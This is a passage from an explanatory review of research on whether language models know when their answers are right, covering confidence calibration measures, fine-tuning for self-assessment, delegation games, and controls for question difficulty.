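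Cacioli instead measured how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. If a model is right half the time, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about each answer. If seeing the model's confidence reduces that to 0.7 bits on average, it has removed 30% of the uncertainty. The table shows the results for 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty removed | AUROC |
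|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 20.6% | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 26.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 15.1% | 0.76 |

More accurate models did not have more informative confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on these questions and zero on the other 3,000. The −0.80 means little, because with only four models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time.

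Grading mistakes can distort such comparisons. In an earlier study by Cacioli, the automatic grader rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. The study reported that accuracy and informativeness ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. Correcting the grading raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from most informative to third. Some grading errors remain, so the exact order is still uncertain.

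Raising the temperature generally lowered accuracy for all four models. But between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the share of uncertainty that confidence removed varied by less than 3 percentage points for three models, and by about 10 for Llama-3-8B-Base. So for most of these models, accuracy could change without much change in how well confidence tracked it.

The differences between models affect how much accuracy improves when only the more confident answers are kept. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raised Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy by 26.3 points, to 74.0%, and Gemma's by 17.4 points, to 80.1%. Gemma had less room to improve, since perfect selection would have added 37.3 points to its accuracy and 47.8 to Llama's. But Gemma also achieved a smaller share of its possible gain, 47% compared with Llama's 55%.

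This measure accounts for how often a model is right, but unlike the M-ratio, it doesn't set a ceiling based on the evidence available to the model. It therefore can't show whether Gemma's confidence failed to reflect some of that evidence or whether its mistakes were harder to detect.

### Training models to predict their accuracy

If self-knowledge is a separate ability, training should be able to improve it without improving the model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), Park, Meyerson and colleagues tested this with trivia questions. They asked a model each question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer.

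They scored the yes-or-no replies with a version of d' that counts "yes" as a hit when the model's answer is right and as a false alarm when it is wrong. Simple agreement between replies and results is a misleading measure. Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its results 90.7% of the time, more often than those of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have matched more often. It said "yes" to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, for a d' of only 0.68. Claude said "yes" to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong, for a d' of 0.95.

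The researchers then trained five small open models by making many slightly altered copies of each and moving its weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes-or-no reply matched the result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, d' rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so better answers can't explain the improvement. Accuracy rose in the other four models, which makes their gains harder to interpret. Self-assessment also improved on made-up facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand, so the models had probably learned more than which trivia topics they were good at.

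*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what such training teaches. The researchers tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They asked the model for its confidence before it answered and allowed no written reasoning.

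Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation (r) of 0.04. The researchers then fine-tuned each model together with a probe, a simple formula that computes a prediction from the network's internal activity. On topics left out of the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure, which was based on what the models wrote. Some of the information may have been inside the untrained models without appearing in their stated confidence.

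The trained predictions often followed how consistently a model would answer instead of whether it would be right. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts everything on one option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's choices ÷ logarithm of the number of options)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and puts 97% probability on Sydney and 1% on each of the other three options, including Canberra. Its accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88. If it had put 97% on Canberra, its accuracy would be 97% and its consistency still 0.88. A prediction based on consistency is equally high in both cases, so it can't distinguish a reliably wrong answer from a reliably right one.

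Qwen3.5-9B showed this pattern on medical questions. After training on other medical topics, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The predictions were far too high for many questions on which it kept choosing the same wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although its accuracy was often lower than that.

In arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test problems fell between easier and harder types in the training data, while the medical and scientific tests covered new subjects. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or science, their predictions also followed consistency. Across individual questions,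 the predictions moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like the training data.

The researchers liken accuracy tracking to what an outsider could learn by studying a model's results, and consistency tracking to a model reading its own state. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training and carried over to new subjects. It is useful because consistent answers are usually right, particularly when a model is good at the task. But for the same reason, if two models read their own consistency equally well, the stronger one would still appear to have better self-knowledge.

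### Inferring confidence from choices

Researchers can also measure self-knowledge without asking models how confident they are. Psychologists who study animals let them decline difficult trials and check whether they decline the ones they would fail. Ackerman (2025) adapted this method in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a record of a teammate's results, then decides whether to answer each question or let the teammate answer it. The goal is to maximize the team's score, so the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

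A model could play sensibly by recognising questions that anyone would find hard. Ackerman therefore adjusted for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. Where token probabilities were available, he also adjusted for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these adjustments, many models still tended to answer the questions they had previously got right, but the correlation was never above 0.3. The correlation with uncertainty, measured from the probabilities a model had given to the answer options, reached nearly 0.5. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones generally did better.

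The models often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were relatively good at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

A model's choice to answer or delegate also depends on more than self-knowledge. Most OpenAI models were biased towards answering for themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Such a model might know which questions it will fail and still answer them itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with whether they later gave their answer to an imaginary user or said "I don't know". Confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer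 was right.

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must give a different one, without seeing the earlier answer. To succeed, it has to predict what it would have answered and avoid that. In a control version, the model is told only that its answer was lost. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the control, in ways that random guessing or choosing implausible options could not explain. Even the best models changed only about half as many answers as they should have. Success at this game did not closely track success at delegating, so predicting one's own answer may be a different ability from knowing whether it is right.

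### Ruling out difficulty

Ackerman adjusted only for the signs of difficulty he thought to measure. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a more general control. They trained a predictor to say whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using only the question and none of Llama's internal activity. Its text encoder had only 22.7 million weights, far too few to store many of the answers. The predictor's AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

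An AUROC of 0.80 that looks like self-knowledge may therefore come mostly from recognising hard questions. A probe of Llama's internal activity scored 0.89 on the set where the question-only predictor scored 0.83, so access to Llama added only 0.06. When the researchers tested both on subjects missing from the training data, the question-only predictor fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, and the probe's advantage doubled to about 0.13.

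This remainder can overstate self-knowledge, because a small encoder can miss signs of difficulty that a larger model would notice. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the share of five other models that failed a question predicted a model's own failures with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, while a probe of the model's own activity reached only 0.58 to 0.72. Other models' results are available only for questions they have already been asked, but they show how much of a model's failure comes from difficulties it shares with other models.

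Questions that some models get right and others get wrong are more revealing. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activity or another model's. Over all questions, the two kinds of probe usually did about equally well, because the models were both right or both wrong at least three-quarters of the time. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes using the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that recalling a fact leaves a trace specific to the model.

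Information in a model's internal activity may not appear in its output. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 leading models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. When they removed the questions on which all the models agreed, the link between confidence and performance largely disappeared. It seemed to persist in mathematics only because reasoning models solved the problems before answering whether they could.

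Another way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare several attempts by one model at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Partway through an attempt, before the model had stated an answer, a probe distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, based on only 73 pairs of attempts. In a larger set, the right attempt took longer to reach its answer in 78% of pairs, so the probe may have been detecting that the model was still working.

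### How far the separation goes

The M-ratio corrects for how well a model does a task, but a model could get a high ratio by recognizing which questions would be hard for anyone. The difficulty controls address that, but they don't set a ceiling based on the model's performance. A stronger test would calculate the ratio within groups of equally difficult questions. Existing results show that task performance and informative confidence can change separately, most clearly in Qwen2.5-1.5B's training, but they are much weaker evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects knowledge of its own particular strengths.

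These measures don't carry over directly to other second-order abilities, because each compares an answer with a separate judgement of whether that answer is right. When a model combines two skills, it produces one result and no such judgement. For skill combination, the nearest equivalent to the ceiling on AUROC is the product baseline, which assumes independent errors.

When a model names the skill a problem requires, it produces an output separate from its answer. But a skill label doesn't predict success or failure, and there may be no single correct label to compare it with. There is also no theory of how well a model that solves 80% of a set of problems should be able to name the skills they require, so nobody can calculate how much of the model's knowledge its labels leave out.

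Signal detection theory applies only partly to revision. Deciding whether a draft is right is a two-way judgement, so d' can measure it, but this takes more than a hit rate. GPT-3.5, for example, recognised 82% of its wrong answers. Its d' for spotting errors would be 2.2 if it also rejected 10% of its right answers, but less than 0.7 if it rejected 60% of them. The ceiling behind the M-ratio no longer applies, because rereading a draft can produce new evidence. Nor does d' measure whether a model can repair the mistakes it finds. Having different models revise the same draft is a better test of that.
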